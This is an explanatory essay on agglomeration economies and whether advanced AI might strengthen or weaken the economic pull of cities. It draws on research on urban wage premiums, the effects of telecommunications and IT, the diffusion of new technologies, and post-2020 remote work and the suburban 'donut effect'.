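# Will advanced AI strengthen or weaken the economic pull of cities?

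## What pulls work into cities, and how strong is the pull?

Firms and workers pay far more for offices and homes in large cities than in small towns, largely because people who work near many others tend to produce more. Economists call these productivity gains agglomeration economies. Advanced AI could weaken the pull of cities by giving people anywhere the knowledge they now pick up from those around them. Or it could strengthen that pull by mostly raising the output of the skilled workers already concentrated in cities.

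The pull needs explaining, because cheap land is plentiful. Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, point out that buildings and paving covered only 1.9 percent of the United States by 1992, yet almost all recent development was within a kilometre of earlier development. Natural advantages account for little of this. The land under Chicago resembles other stretches of the Lake Michigan shore that were never densely built up. In 1978 the economist David Starrett published a theorem showing that if land is uniform, moving goods costs money, and small workshops are as efficient as large ones, competition leaves every place making everything for itself. Cities therefore depend on some advantage of scale. Hardly any single activity has one large enough to sustain a city, so factory towns are rare.

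Land is expensive in dense places, so workers there need higher pay to cover the cost of living. A firm that pays both the higher rent and the higher wages would do better elsewhere unless its workers produced more in the city. Autor (2019), in *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*, infers from this that something about density must raise productivity, though economists do not fully understand what.

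### Sharing, matching and learning

The standard list of causes goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall, who in 1890 described three advantages of an industry gathering in one place. Their modern names are labour market pooling, input sharing and knowledge spillovers (Strange 2008). Duranton and Puga regrouped them by how they work into sharing, matching and learning, since the same model can describe firms finding better workers, parts or ideas.

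Sharing spreads a large fixed cost over many users. An ice hockey rink is their example: a town of a thousand people can keep one busy, but no household can build itself a thousandth of a rink. Firms share specialised suppliers in much the same way. In Duranton and Puga's model, each supplier must cover a fixed cost before it earns anything, so it needs a certain volume of business to survive. When the local industry's workforce doubles, the number of suppliers doubles and each stays the same size. The firms that buy from them now have twice as many specialised inputs to draw on, and the wider range makes them more productive. The algebra reduces to

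Y = L^(1+e)

where Y is the industry's total output, L is its workforce, and e is larger the harder it is to replace one supplier's product with another's. Output grows faster than the workforce, although no buyer gains anything from being big itself.

Matching is the better fit between workers and jobs, or firms and suppliers, that a large local market allows. A lawyer who knows both patents and battery chemistry will mostly do other work in a small town. In a large city she can probably find an employer who needs that combination, and another if the first treats her badly, which makes it safer to specialise. Pay records fit this account. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023) found in *Location, Location, Location* that highly skilled workers and high-paying employers pair up more consistently in larger American labour markets than in smaller ones.

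Learning covers the creation, spread and build-up of knowledge. Some of it happens through knowledge spillovers, in which useful knowledge passes between people without payment, often because they are near one another. For example, a junior programmer might hear over lunch how another company's team fixed a fault. Nobody records these exchanges, so economists look for their effects on later pay. Card and colleagues examined Americans who were under 26 in 2010. Among those now working outside the ten largest labour markets, each past year of work in those ten markets had raised earnings by about 3.3 percent, compared with about 1.6 percent for a year worked elsewhere, on top of the usual rise with age. An earlier study of Spanish workers found a similar pattern. People evidently keep some benefit from big-city work after they leave, though it could be a better first employer or a better network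 as easily as knowledge.

This uncertainty matters for AI because learning is the mechanism most directly affected when knowledge is easy to get anywhere, and also the one economists understand least. In *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, Puga (2009) judged that economists had good models of sharing and matching but too shallow an understanding of how people learn in cities.

### How productivity rises with size

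One equation usually stands in for all three mechanisms:

Y = A × N^g

Here Y is output per worker, N is the city's population, and A is everything else that makes the city productive, such as its port or its schools. The exponent g is the city-size elasticity, the percentage by which productivity rises when the population is one percent larger. (The model of shared suppliers has the same shape: divide its total output by the workforce L, and output per worker is L^e.)

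With g = 0.05, doubling a city's population raises output per worker by about 3.5 percent (2^0.05 ≈ 1.035). Cities differ greatly in size, so the productivity gaps between them can be much larger. A city with a hundred times the population of another, and alike in all other ways, would produce about 26 percent more per worker.

Goff, who reviews research on how cities change with size, gives 0.05 to 0.10 as the usual range of measured values. At the upper end, doubling a city's size is worth about 7 percent. Goff also lists reasons to distrust these numbers. Results depend on how researchers draw city boundaries and which statistical method they use, and small samples of incomes can produce a size effect where none exists. A comparison of many cities in one year is also weak evidence of what happens to one city as it grows. The most serious doubt is about cause and effect, since pay in a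 city may be high for some other reason, and the city may be large because high pay attracted people. Goff still calls the evidence that agglomeration economies exist "overwhelming", and the disagreement is over their size.

### Sorting

Much of the difficulty comes from sorting, the tendency of people who would earn more anywhere to live in large cities. An accountant who would out-earn her colleagues in any town may well settle in New York because she likes the theatre. Her salary raises the city's average even though working there has not increased her pay. The raw urban wage premium, the extra pay earned in large cities, includes this effect, so only a premium corrected for sorting measures how much cities themselves raise pay. If sorting explained the whole gap, moving an ordinary worker to a big city would not raise output, and AI would have little urban productivity advantage to erode.

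The most convincing way to separate the effect of the workers from the effect of the place is to follow the same people from job to job. Card and colleagues did this with US payroll records for about 110 million workers between 2010 and 2018. They split each person's earnings into a part that stays with the person, a part that belongs to the employer, and adjustments for age and date. Then they averaged the employer part over all the workplaces in each commuting zone, an area where people both live and work. Workers and places each accounted for about half of the difference in average pay between zones, and for about half of the link between pay and city size.

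Average wages in San Francisco, San Jose and Washington are roughly 35 percent above the national average. After the correction, the estimated premium for working in one of these cities, or in New York, is 10 to 18 percent over the average zone. The elasticity of raw hourly wages with respect to a zone's population is 0.068. Adjusting for schooling, experience, industry and other traits that surveys record lowers it only to 0.056, because surveys miss much of what employers pay for. Taking half off the raw figure for sorting would leave about 0.034, which means wages rise about 2.4 percent when population doubles.

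Studies that compare a mover's pay before and after a move without tracking the employer will understate what the place contributes. On average, people who moved between zones gained or lost only a little more than half of what the zones' premiums would predict. Card and colleagues trace most of the shortfall to employers. People who move to a high-paying area tend to join firms that rank lower among local employers than their old firms did in the area they left, and the reverse is true of people who move to a lower-paying area.

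### Has the premium shrunk?

Payroll records of this kind do not go back far, so *The Urban Wage Premium in Historical Perspective* (Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens, 2023) uses US census samples, which cover different people each decade. It includes only men aged 25 to 65 who had worked at least half the year. To correct for sorting, it adds the average recorded traits of each place's residents to the regression. If educated or married people favour places with certain attractions, people with unrecorded talents probably respond to the same attractions, so the averages carry information about unrecorded traits too. This removes the effect of sorting, provided the recorded traits are varied enough to capture every attraction that matters.

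| Year | Raw urban wage gap (%) | Premium corrected for sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 31.6 | 13.2 |
| 1950 | 21.9 | 16.2 |
| 1960 | 23.6 | 13.4 |
| 1970 | 23.6 | 9.2 |
| 1980 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| 1990 | 25.6 | about 5 |
| 2000 | 31.4 | about 5 |
| 2010 | 30.1 | about 5 |

The two columns diverge after 1980. The raw gap between metropolitan areas and the rest of the country rises by ten points, while the corrected premium gradually falls to less than a third of its 1950 level.

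Part of the rise in the raw urban wage gap since 1980 probably reflects very high salaries at the top of city pay scales. *Urbanization in the United States, 1800-2000* (Boustan, Bunten and Hearey, 2013) puts the raw gap at 15 to 40 percent over two centuries, and its series also dips in mid-century and recovers after 1980. But when Butts and colleagues compare average log wages, which give less weight to very high earners, the raw gap stays near 20 percent from 1980 onward.

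The fall in the corrected premium also calls for some caution. The same paper's abstract gives lower figures than its text, about 12 percent for 1940 and 1950 and "a few percent" for 2010, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the levels. The method may also correct too much. Its controls include the share of graduates among a place's residents and a measure of the place's access to markets. If educated neighbours make one another more productive, some of what the method removes as sorting is really agglomeration. That error would have grown over time, because the graduate share in urban areas was barely above the rural share in 1940 (8.8 against 7.6 percent) but far above it in 2010 (36.4 against 22.2 percent). Butts and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the modern gap to sorting and personal characteristics. The payroll study, which does not use such controls,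 puts sorting at about half, though it compares labour markets with one another rather than urban areas with rural ones.

Goff concludes from the corrected series that agglomeration economies are probably weakening already, and that AI would speed up an existing trend. That is a fair reading for the workforce as a whole, but it fits graduates much less well.

### Graduates and everyone else

Autor measured how steeply hourly pay rises with population density across 722 US commuting zones, separately for each education level. His figures are elasticities, like g, but for density instead of population, and they are not adjusted for skill differences that the data don't record.

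| Education | 1950 | 1990 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.098 | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| High school | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| Some college | 0.071 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| College degree | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Postgraduate | 0.015 | 0.082 | 0.086 |

In 1990, a doubling of density was associated with about 5.4 percent higher pay for workers whose education ended with high school. By 2015 the figure had fallen to 2 percent, while for college graduates it was about 5.6 percent in both years. The ranking was reversed in 1950, when the least educated workers gained most from density and people with postgraduate training gained almost nothing.

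Autor's explanation is that city jobs for people without degrees changed. In 1970, these workers were about 25 percentage points more likely to hold middle-skill office and factory jobs in the densest zones than in the least dense. They worked near the managers and engineers who oversaw them, and so shared in the city's productivity. Automation and foreign competition then eliminated much of the factory work, and office computers eliminated much of the clerical work. By 2015 the difference had vanished, and workers without degrees were doing much the same cleaning, driving and serving in cities as elsewhere. Autor (2020) adds that the losses were greatest among Black and Hispanic workers, especially Black men. The timing fits this explanation, but Autor describes the case as circumstantial because wages in one occupation depend on what happens in the others.

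It is less clear how much of the graduates' advantage comes from the city itself. In the 2010s the pay of workers with 16 years of schooling rose with city size at a rate of 0.071, against 0.030 for those with 12 years. Card and colleagues find that about two thirds of the wider pay gap in larger places arises because the more skilled graduates choose to live there. Most of the remainder arises because big cities have more jobs in high-paying industries and graduates get them. Only about a tenth comes from a larger local premium for graduates. The corrected estimates of Butts and colleagues still put graduates' premium 3 to 5 points above that of other workers. A city's hold on graduates therefore seems to depend heavily on its employers, so the location of high-paying industries matters as much as any general benefit of living among many people.

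### Why cities stop growing

If large cities make people more productive, something must keep everyone from moving to the largest one. Economists explain this with spatial equilibrium, a state in which differences in wages, rents and amenities offset one another, so similar people have no reason to move. When firms in one city become more productive, they offer higher wages and attract workers. The newcomers compete for limited housing or live farther out and commute longer, so rents rise and roads fill up. People stop coming when rents and congestion cancel out the higher pay for the next person considering the move. The main result is a bigger city where builders can add homes easily and higher rents where they cannot, in which case landowners collect much of the gain.

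American data show a broadly similar pattern. Card and colleagues find that housing costs rise with city size at least fast enough to cancel the extra pay, so someone who moves to a larger place can expect to have no more money left after paying for housing. They infer that big cities offer other things people value. But Butts and colleagues find that the corrected premium barely changes when they subtract average rents from income. One likely reason is that their controls for a place's residents also absorb much of the difference in rents. Card and colleagues' payroll study is the better guide to what a mover can expect.

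Housing became more expensive relative to income while the corrected premium fell. Goff cites estimates that the median American house cost a little over 3 times the median income in 1990 and 5.5 times in 2022, and puts the ratio in the San Francisco Bay Area above 10. Cities such as San Francisco and New York, where wages and housing costs are both very high, are known as superstar cities. Their housing costs help explain why workers without degrees have largely stopped moving to rich regions, and Autor adds that the higher pay that once drew them has also faded.

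Any test of AI's effect on cities should therefore include rents. If AI made San Francisco's workers more productive, the city's housing costs might climb while its population barely changed. If AI weakened a city's pull, rents could fall well before the population did. Researchers use two measures to judge which places AI should affect. Exposure is the share of tasks in a job or place that AI could do or speed up, and it is not a forecast of job loss. Adoption is how much people or firms in a place actually use AI.

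## Did earlier technologies that shrank distance weaken cities?

There were too few offices for most of the 40 years after the journalist Alvin Toffler predicted in 1980 that they would empty, according to Conversable Economist's *Cities and Pandemics* (2022). Writers have predicted the end of cities since the railway and the telegraph, which some Victorians expected to bring the "annihilation of space and time", as Goff recounts. Frances Cairncross argued in the 1997 book *The Death of Distance* that cheap telecommunications would make cities less important by letting people work from home.

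The forecasters were right that long-distance communication would become cheap. The real price of a three-minute call between New York and London fell by more than 99 percent from 1930 to 2000, as Glaeser and Ponzetto report in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* (2010). Big American cities did suffer at first. Of the twenty that had more than 450,000 people in 1950, all but Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle had shrunk by 1980. New York, San Francisco and Boston later recovered, but Detroit and Cleveland did not. In 1977 average pay in Detroit's county was slightly higher than in Manhattan, but by 2002 it was less than 60 percent of Manhattan's.

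Glaeser and Ponzetto argue that cheaper communication can explain both outcomes. Once managers could run a distant factory by phone, firms moved production to cheaper land, and cities lost factory jobs. But cheaper production also made new products more profitable, which raised the pay of the people who designed and financed them. In their model, those people stay in the city, where ideas pass between them most easily. City land prices fall while factories are leaving and rise again once the last one has gone.

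Manhattan's payrolls changed in roughly this way. Manufacturing made up about 20 percent of them in 1977, and by 2002 finance and insurance alone made up almost 40 percent. This evidence is suggestive at best, as Glaeser and Ponzetto admit, because many other things changed in those years. The model also assumes that innovators lose more than anyone else by working far apart, which needs justification when a call to anywhere costs almost nothing.

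### Calls that lead to meetings

Gaspar and Glaeser offered one in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (1996), a working paper that became a journal article in 1998. Cuberes (2013), in *Are Internet and Face-to-Face Contacts Substitutes or Complements?*, sets out the model. Two people begin a joint project and discover how well they work together. Call the quality of the match q. The project returns q × f(i), where i is the intensity of their collaboration and f rises more and more slowly. They can collaborate in two ways:

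By phone: i = b_E × t

In person: i = b_F × (t − T)

Here t is the time they spend and T is the time they lose in arranging and travelling to a meeting. The model assumes that b_F is larger than b_E, so an hour together achieves more than an hour on the phone. A weak match isn't worth the trip, but a strong one is, and somewhere between them lies a cutoff, q*. If f(i) is twice the square root of i, for example, and each hour costs c, then

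q* = c × √(T / (b_F − b_E))

In this model, a city is a place where T is small because the people worth meeting are close by. A smaller T lowers the cutoff, so city residents meet more often.

When phones improve, b_E rises. This raises the cutoff, so some pairs who used to meet now call each other instead, which is the effect Cairncross had in mind. But relationships also become more rewarding on average, so people start more of them, and some of the new ones turn out to be strong enough to justify meetings.

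Better phones can reduce the share of working relationships that need meetings while increasing the number of relationships, and either effect can be larger. Suppose a consultant has 100 working relationships and meets 30 of those people in person, and better phones reduce the share she meets to 25 percent. If she still has 100 relationships, she now meets only 25 people. With 120 she meets 30, as before, and with 130 she meets 32 or 33. If every relationship that needs meetings takes the same amount of time, cities gain when the number of relationships grows by a larger factor than the share needing meetings shrinks. Whether that happens depends mostly on how readily people make new contacts when contacts become more useful, which cannot be determined from theory.

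The model's prediction also depends on the assumption that meeting in person is better than communicating electronically. Tranos and Ioannides (2021), in *Ubiquitous digital technologies and spatial structure; an update*, point out that without this assumption the model would predict the opposite, and that video calls are far better than anything available in the 1990s. As b_E approaches b_F in the formula for the cutoff, q* rises without limit and people stop meeting.

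Gaspar and Glaeser's evidence came largely from telephone records. In the mid-1970s, more than 40 percent of American calls went to places within two miles, and more than 75 percent to places within six. In Japan, people made fewer calls between prefectures that were farther apart. Cuberes found the same pattern in internet traffic between cities in 2008, though only for 70 of the busiest routes. The data also did not distinguish messages to colleagues from searches that happened to reach a distant server.

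These patterns show that people mostly phone those they also meet, but not that cheaper calls caused more meetings, since neighbours have more to talk about whatever a call costs. Cuberes also cites a Canadian study in which heavy internet users spent less time with the people living near them. Gaspar and Glaeser concluded only that telecommunications may complement cities, or at least are not a strong substitute for them.

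### Internet use and the size of cities

A more direct test is whether big cities gained or lost ground as phones and the internet spread. Researchers usually measure this by ranking a country's cities by population and fitting a line:

ln(rank) = a + ζ × ln(population)

The second-largest city has half the population of the largest if ζ is −1, but only about 40 percent if ζ is −0.75, roughly Japan's value. A value closer to zero therefore means the biggest cities are more dominant.

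In *The effect of information and communication technologies on urban structure* (2008), Ioannides, Overman and colleagues found that more telephone lines per person made city sizes more even, which suggests that phones helped people spread out. The internet seemed to have the same effect, but the evidence was thin. In *ICT and cities revisited* (2020), Tranos and Ioannides added more years of data and found that landlines, mobile phones and the internet all dispersed people. A year later, they reported that landlines dispersed people but the internet concentrated them in large cities.

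Tranos and Ioannides attribute the contradiction to how each dataset defines a city. If 100,000 people move from a city to a suburb just outside its official limits, a dataset that follows those limits shows the city shrinking and a small town growing, while one that counts the whole built-up region as one place shows no change. The 2021 study used United Nations figures for urban agglomerations, which are meant to include such suburbs, and left out agglomerations with fewer than 300,000 people. The earlier studies used a different dataset with no such minimum. So the internet could have moved people out of city centres without moving them away from large urban regions.

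The worldwide effect estimated in the 2021 study is also tiny. A hundredfold increase in internet users would change ζ by less than 0.01, while ζ ranges from about −0.7 to −1.9 across countries.

Its results for individual places look larger. Among some 440 American urban areas, one where internet use was 10 percentage points higher in 2013 had climbed about 9 more places in the population rankings by 2018. Among several thousand towns and villages in England and Wales, a 10 percent faster download speed was associated with a gain of about 4 places, and the effect was stronger in the smaller ones. This suggests that fast internet helps towns as well as big cities.

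But these figures depend heavily on a statistical correction. Growing places may attract better internet, so Tranos and Ioannides use only the part of the variation in internet provision that is predicted by the share of residents with degrees in the American case and by the number of universities in the British one. Without the correction, the American effect falls to 5 places and the British one to about half a place. The correction works only if graduates and universities affect a town's growth through the internet alone, which is hard to believe. The paper's own check on the American correction also gives a p-value of 0.02, which counts against it by the usual standard. The safest reading is that the internet did not disperse people on anything like the scale Cairncross expected, but it remains unclear whether it concentrated them.

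### Why expensive cities replaced their clerks first

Firms also used computers to do office work, and this changed expensive cities more than cheap ones. If software that can do a bookkeeper's job costs $60,000 a year, a small-town firm that pays its bookkeeper $50,000 will keep her, but a New York firm that has to pay $70,000 because of local rents will buy the software. Computers cost about the same everywhere, but wages are higher where housing is more expensive, so firms in the most expensive cities have the greatest incentive to replace workers.

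Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro tested this idea in *IT and Urban Polarization* (2021), which a journal published in revised form in January 2026. They combined census records with a commercial database of technology spending at more than 200,000 American workplaces in 2015. Firms in New York and San Francisco spent over 50 percent more on information technology per worker than firms in cheap cities such as Janesville, Wisconsin, according to their article *Inequality is an urban affair, and it's due to new tech* (2021). The differences were smaller after adjustments for industry, workplace size and local conditions. Workplaces in a city with rents 21 percent higher then spent 3.7 percent more per worker, or 2.2 percent more when the comparison was among branches of the same firm.

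The jobs most at risk were routine office jobs, such as bookkeeping, data entry and administrative support. In 1990 these jobs made up a larger share of employment in expensive cities than in cheap ones, but by 2015 they made up a smaller share. Their share fell by about 4.5 percentage points more in the most expensive cities than in the cheapest, a large difference given that the average share in 2015 was 23 percent. Real pay in these jobs fell by 2.6 percent on average over the period, but by 5.1 percent in cities with rents 21 percent above average.

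Spending data from a single year cannot show what caused a 25-year decline, so Eeckhout and colleagues built a model in which workers choose cities and occupations while firms choose between people and computers. Its key numbers are elasticities of substitution, which measure how strongly firms shift from workers to computers when computers become cheaper relative to pay. The American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026) lists the published version's values as 2.5 for routine office workers and 0.87 for non-routine office workers such as scientists and engineers.

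Computing became about 65 percent cheaper between 1990 and 2015. In the simplest case, with wages unchanged, an elasticity of 2.5 means firms would use about 14 times as much computing per routine worker and spend nearly five times as much on it relative to those workers' pay. With an elasticity of 0.87, they would use about 2.5 times as much per engineer and spend slightly less on it relative to the engineer's pay. Cheaper computing therefore displaced clerks and made engineers more valuable.

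When the economists ran their model with computer prices held at the 1990 level, the gap in routine job losses between expensive and cheap cities shrank by about 30 percent. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes. For instance, firms may have sent some of the work abroad, and routine jobs also declined faster in cities that started with more graduates.

These changes did not empty the expensive cities. Average pay rose with city size about as steeply in 2015 as in 1980, but pay within expensive cities became much more unequal. This fits Autor's account, in which city workers without degrees lost their middle-skill jobs while graduates kept their advantage. Hedtrich expects AI to have its greatest effects in expensive cities too, because the same reasoning applies to any tool whose price doesn't depend on local rents.

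### How jobs in new technologies spread

New technologies also create jobs, which start in very few places. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) searched patents, company earnings calls and job advertisements for phrases tied to particular inventions, such as "cloud computing". They traced 56 percent of the most economically important technologies to two areas, Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities in the American Northeast.

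Hiring then spreads slowly. In an early version of the study covering 20 technologies, which Bloom describes in Stanford HAI's *Tracking the Growth of New Technology Jobs* (2020), the five largest local labour markets had 45 percent of a technology's jobs in its first year and 38 percent ten years later. The published paper estimates that jobs take around 50 years to spread out fully, but this extrapolates from a much shorter record of online job advertisements and could be well off.

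Low-skilled jobs spread much faster than high-skilled ones. In Bloom's example, the first smartphone jobs were for engineers and scientists, many of them in Silicon Valley, and jobs selling and repairing the phones followed all over the country. On average, about two thirds of the first people hired to work with a new technology have degrees, but 12 years later fewer than half of new hires do. Another early account, VoxEU's *How disruptive technologies diffuse*, estimates that the low-skilled jobs are almost evenly spread within 20 years. The high-skilled jobs remain clustered for decades around the places that developed the technology.

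The city where a technology began therefore holds the best-paid jobs in a growing industry for a long time, while other places gain mostly lower-paid ones. That city need not be the largest. Early hiring tended to be strongest near research universities and in areas with many graduates.

### Waves that reorder cities

Over a century, such advantages can determine which cities grow. Berkes, Gaetani and Mestieri (2024) studied this in *Technological Waves, Knowledge Diffusion, and Local Growth* by matching American patents to the population of 485 commuting zones between 1890 and 2010. They define a technological wave as a long-term change in each field's share of a country's inventions. Heavy industry's share grew in the early twentieth century, for example, and by 2010 physics and electricity accounted for more than half of all patents.

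A city's exposure to a wave depends on what its inventors already work on. In the simplest version of the model,

Exposure = Σ (field's share of the city's patents × field's national growth)

Suppose electronics is growing by 50 percent and vehicle technology is shrinking by 20 percent. A city with 80 percent of its patents in electronics and the rest in vehicles has an exposure of +36 percent, and a city with the opposite mix has an exposure of −6 percent, regardless of population. Detroit had about 43 percent of its patents in transport and mechanical engineering in 1910, and its mix changed little for the rest of the century. This helped the city while those fields were growing and hurt it afterwards.

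Cities with inventors in growing fields gained population faster. Other cities had trouble catching up because ideas spread slowly. Inventors mostly cite patents from nearby places and from their own field, so it is hard for a city full of engine designers to take up electronics. In the model, this slow spread of ideas accounts for nearly two thirds of the link between a city's exposure to growing fields and its population growth. Distance between places and distance between fields each contribute about half of that.

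Specialising therefore makes a city's growth less predictable. If a city as diversified as Boston became as specialised as Austin, the standard deviation of its growth over 40 years would rise by 4.6 percentage points, because its growth would depend more on a few fields. Berkes and colleagues also simulated the coming decades, including a future in which remote collaboration spreads ideas between places more easily and AI helps inventors combine ideas from different fields. The effects varied widely between cities, and some scenarios reversed the fortunes of today's most successful innovation hubs. These projections come from a model fitted to the past, but they suggest that AI could help some large cities and harm others even if the average pull of cities stayed the same.

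Rents and existing skills should shape where AI has its effects, much as they did with computers. Gaspar and Glaeser's argument about meetings is less certain to apply to AI. The telegraph, the telephone and the internet carried messages between people, so each improvement made it easier to know more people, some of whom were worth meeting. AI can answer a question without involving another person. If people consult it when they would once have asked a colleague, they may form fewer relationships, and cities would lose the additional meetings that offset those replaced by calls. If AI lets people take on larger projects with others, they may have more reason to meet. Earlier technologies don't show which will happen.

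## What did remote work change after 2020?

In March 2020 the pandemic sent tens of millions of Americans home to work, mostly from white-collar jobs. Because remote work spread in weeks, its effects on cities should be easier to separate from other changes than those of the telephone and the internet, which took decades to spread. By the summer, some writers expected many of these workers to leave the big cities for good.

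Derek Thompson of The Atlantic predicted that many remote workers would "distribute themselves across the country" instead of living near headquarters they rarely had to visit (quoted in Ohio State University's *The Ripple Effect of Remote Work*, 2020). Mark Zuckerberg expected half of Facebook's employees to be remote within the decade, according to Elinfonet's *The Workforce Is About to Change Dramatically*, a reprint of Thompson's article. Brookings' *Could Big Tech's move to permanent remote work save the American heartland* suggested that the country's most valuable jobs might spread from superstar cities to cheaper places inland. The Atlantic's *Superstar Cities Are in Trouble* went further, suggesting that companies might give up on metropolitan hubs entirely and that the next Silicon Valley might be "nowhere".

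Others expected people to move a much shorter distance. *Cities in a post-COVID world*, a 2021 academic commentary, predicted that affluent professionals would leave city neighbourhoods for suburbs and small towns near superstar cities. Brookings' *What the recovery from the Great Recession reveals about post-pandemic work* predicted that most office jobs would stay in dense areas because people would still come in on some days, but that technology companies might leave Silicon Valley for other large cities.

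### How much work stayed at home

Americans did 7 percent of their full paid workdays at home in 2019 and 26 percent in 2025, according to *The New Geography of Labor Markets* (Akan, Barrero and colleagues, 2025). This measure combines people who never go to an office with hybrid workers, who work some days at home and some at an employer's site.

Full-time remote workers and hybrid workers have very different choices about where to live. *Work from Home and Migration* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a large census survey that counts people as remote workers only if they work mainly or entirely from home. Their share of the workforce rose from 5.3 percent in 2019 to 17.6 percent in 2021 and was still above 13 percent in 2024. Based on other surveys, Bick and colleagues expect it to settle at about 10 percent, roughly double the 2019 share. Full-time remote work remains unusual,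 and a large share of the days now worked at home are worked by hybrid workers, who must still live within reach of an office.

### The donut

In *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities*, Ramani and Bloom (2021) gave the name "donut effect" to the movement of people and spending from the centres of large cities to their suburbs. They combined Postal Service change-of-address records with rent and home-value indices from the property site Zillow. They defined a city's centre as the zip codes within two kilometres of its main business district.

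According to the December 2022 revision of their paper, the centres of the twelve largest American metropolitan areas had lost about 9 percent of their residents and 16 percent of their businesses through net moves out. Home prices there had grown over 20 percentage points less than in the less dense half of zip codes. The effect was smaller in the next 38 largest metropolitan areas and close to zero in the rest.

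After the pandemic, a follow-up paper by Ramani, Alcedo and Bloom, *How working from home reshapes cities* (2024), added Mastercard spending records, which showed the same pattern abroad, in cities such as Sydney, Berlin and Toronto. Across 118 cities, spending in suburbs 10 to 50 miles out grew by about 10 to 15 percentage points relative to spending in the centres, according to City Journal's *Taking Stock of the Work from Home Revolution*.

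American city centres had still not recovered by 2024. They had lost a cumulative 8 percent of their residents, and the gap in home-value growth between centres and suburbs had reached 40 percentage points, according to *For major US cities, the 'donut effect' persists*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Fear of infection can't easily explain why people were still away in 2024, though it could explain why they left in 2020. This shift to the suburbs was also much smaller or absent in cities where fewer people work from home, such as Cleveland and Nashville.

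To find out where people went, the researchers linked the addresses of individual households over time. Of the households that left big-city centres:

| Destination | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Elsewhere in the same metropolitan area | 58 |
| Smaller cities | 29 |
| Other top-twelve cities | 9 |
| Rural areas | 4 |

According to City Journal's breakdown, about 22 of the 58 points in the first row were moves to other dense neighbourhoods just outside the centre, though the row is usually described as a move to the suburbs.

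The percentages also cover only the extra departures. Ramani, Bloom and Alcedo (2023), in *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on US (Global) Cities*, subtracted the moves households made over an equally long period before the pandemic, since people are always leaving city centres. Between March 2020 and December 2021, the extra departures came to about 2.5 percent of the centres' residents. Of those who left, 42 percent moved out of the metropolitan area altogether. They made up only about 1 percent of the centres' residents, and an even smaller share of the metropolitan population, most of which lives outside the centre. New York and San Francisco lost considerably more people to other areas than the rest did.

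### Why hybrid workers stayed close

Commuting on fewer days explains much of the donut. A 45-minute commute each way takes seven and a half hours over a five-day week, while a 90-minute commute made two days a week takes six. A hybrid worker can therefore live twice as far out and still spend less time travelling, but can't move to another part of the country.

Ramani and colleagues use a small model with two metropolitan areas, one larger and better paid, each with a city and a suburb. At the start, the larger area's higher rents offset its higher wages, so no one gains by moving. Hybrid work then halves the cost of commuting, which shifts people from city to suburb in both areas. No one moves between the areas, because people still have to live near the job to earn the higher wage.

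Full-time remote work lets people earn the higher wage anywhere. The rent gap that used to offset the wage gap now has nothing to offset, so people leave the expensive area until the gap closes. For each matching pair of neighbourhoods,

Fall in the population gap = (w_B − w_S) / ε

where w_B and w_S are wages in the big and small areas, the population gap and wages are both in logarithms, and ε is the percentage by which rents rise when the population is one percent larger. If wages were 10 percent higher in the big area and ε were 0.5, the ratio of the big neighbourhood's population to the small one's would fall by about 17 percent. That would be a large dispersal, but it assumes that everyone becomes fully remote. With most people hybrid or fully on site, the model predicts something much closer to what happened.

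Hybrid work may even draw people towards large cities, because it reduces one of their main drawbacks, long commutes. Someone who commutes an hour each way saves six hours a week by working from home three days, while someone who commutes 15 minutes each way saves an hour and a half.

Bjerke, Bond-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Work-from-home, relocation, and shadow effects*, used records of the home and workplace of every worker in Sweden from 2015 to 2022. People in jobs suited to remote work moved outward within Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö, but those living beyond the reach of these cities tended to move closer to them, which hurt the smaller places they left. Sweden has only a few large cities, and the results may not apply to the United States, where net movement between metropolitan areas has been towards smaller ones.

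### Employees farther from their employers

The donut study followed households but did not record their employers. Akan and colleagues had both home and work addresses from the payroll records of Gusto, which handles pay for many American businesses and needs the addresses for tax purposes. They followed about 12,500 employers that operated continuously from 2019 to 2024, and reweighted the employees to resemble the national workforce.

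The average distance between home and workplace rose from 15 miles in 2019 to 26 miles in 2024. The median rose modestly, so most people live about as far from work as before and a minority live much farther away. The share of employees living more than 50 miles from their employer rose from under 4 percent to nearly 10 percent.

Almost all of this increase came from employers hiring across a wider area, rather than from existing staff moving away. Among people who joined their employer after March 2020, 12 percent lived more than fifty miles away in 2024, compared with 5 percent of those who had joined earlier. Akan and colleagues therefore expect distances to keep growing as staff who joined earlier leave.

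Employees who live far from work are disproportionately the kind of worker that large cities had been attracting. In 2024, one in five people earning at least $200,000 lived more than fifty miles from work, compared with one in twenty of those earning less than $50,000. The share was about 30 percent in the information sector, which includes software and media companies, and 3 percent in hotels and restaurants.

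These figures probably understate the change at the most remote-friendly firms, because Akan and colleagues dropped any employer that already had a quarter or more of its staff over fifty miles away before the pandemic. They did this to avoid mistaking a company's tax address for its workplace.

### Moves between metropolitan areas

Bick and colleagues ask whether remote work causes people to move from one metropolitan area to another. From 2015 to 2019, about 3.8 percent of remote workers changed metropolitan area each year, compared with 2.7 percent of commuters. But this difference may arise because people who like moving look for remote jobs.

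A survey that asked people about their work before and after the pandemic gives better evidence. Since February 2020, 5.1 percent of those who commuted throughout had moved to another metropolitan area, compared with 8.6 percent of commuters who had switched to remote work. Some people may have asked to work remotely because they already planned to move, so Bick and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the switching predicted by whether the job could be done from home and whether the employer had changed its policy for the respondent and their co-workers together. This estimate was larger, at 7 to 9 percentage points, but had a wide margin of error. Jobs suited to remote work also tend to be better paid and more mobile in other ways, which the survey's controls may not fully capture.

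Between 2021 and 2024, the rate of moves between metropolitan areas was about 12 percent higher than in 2019. The increase in remote workers accounts for roughly half of that rise, or about 6 percent of all such moves. *Remote Work and Residential Sorting* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the expiry dates of office leases instead, since a firm whose lease happens to run out can give up space and have its staff work from home. It estimates that remote work accounts for 10 percent of migration since 2020, a figure of the same order.

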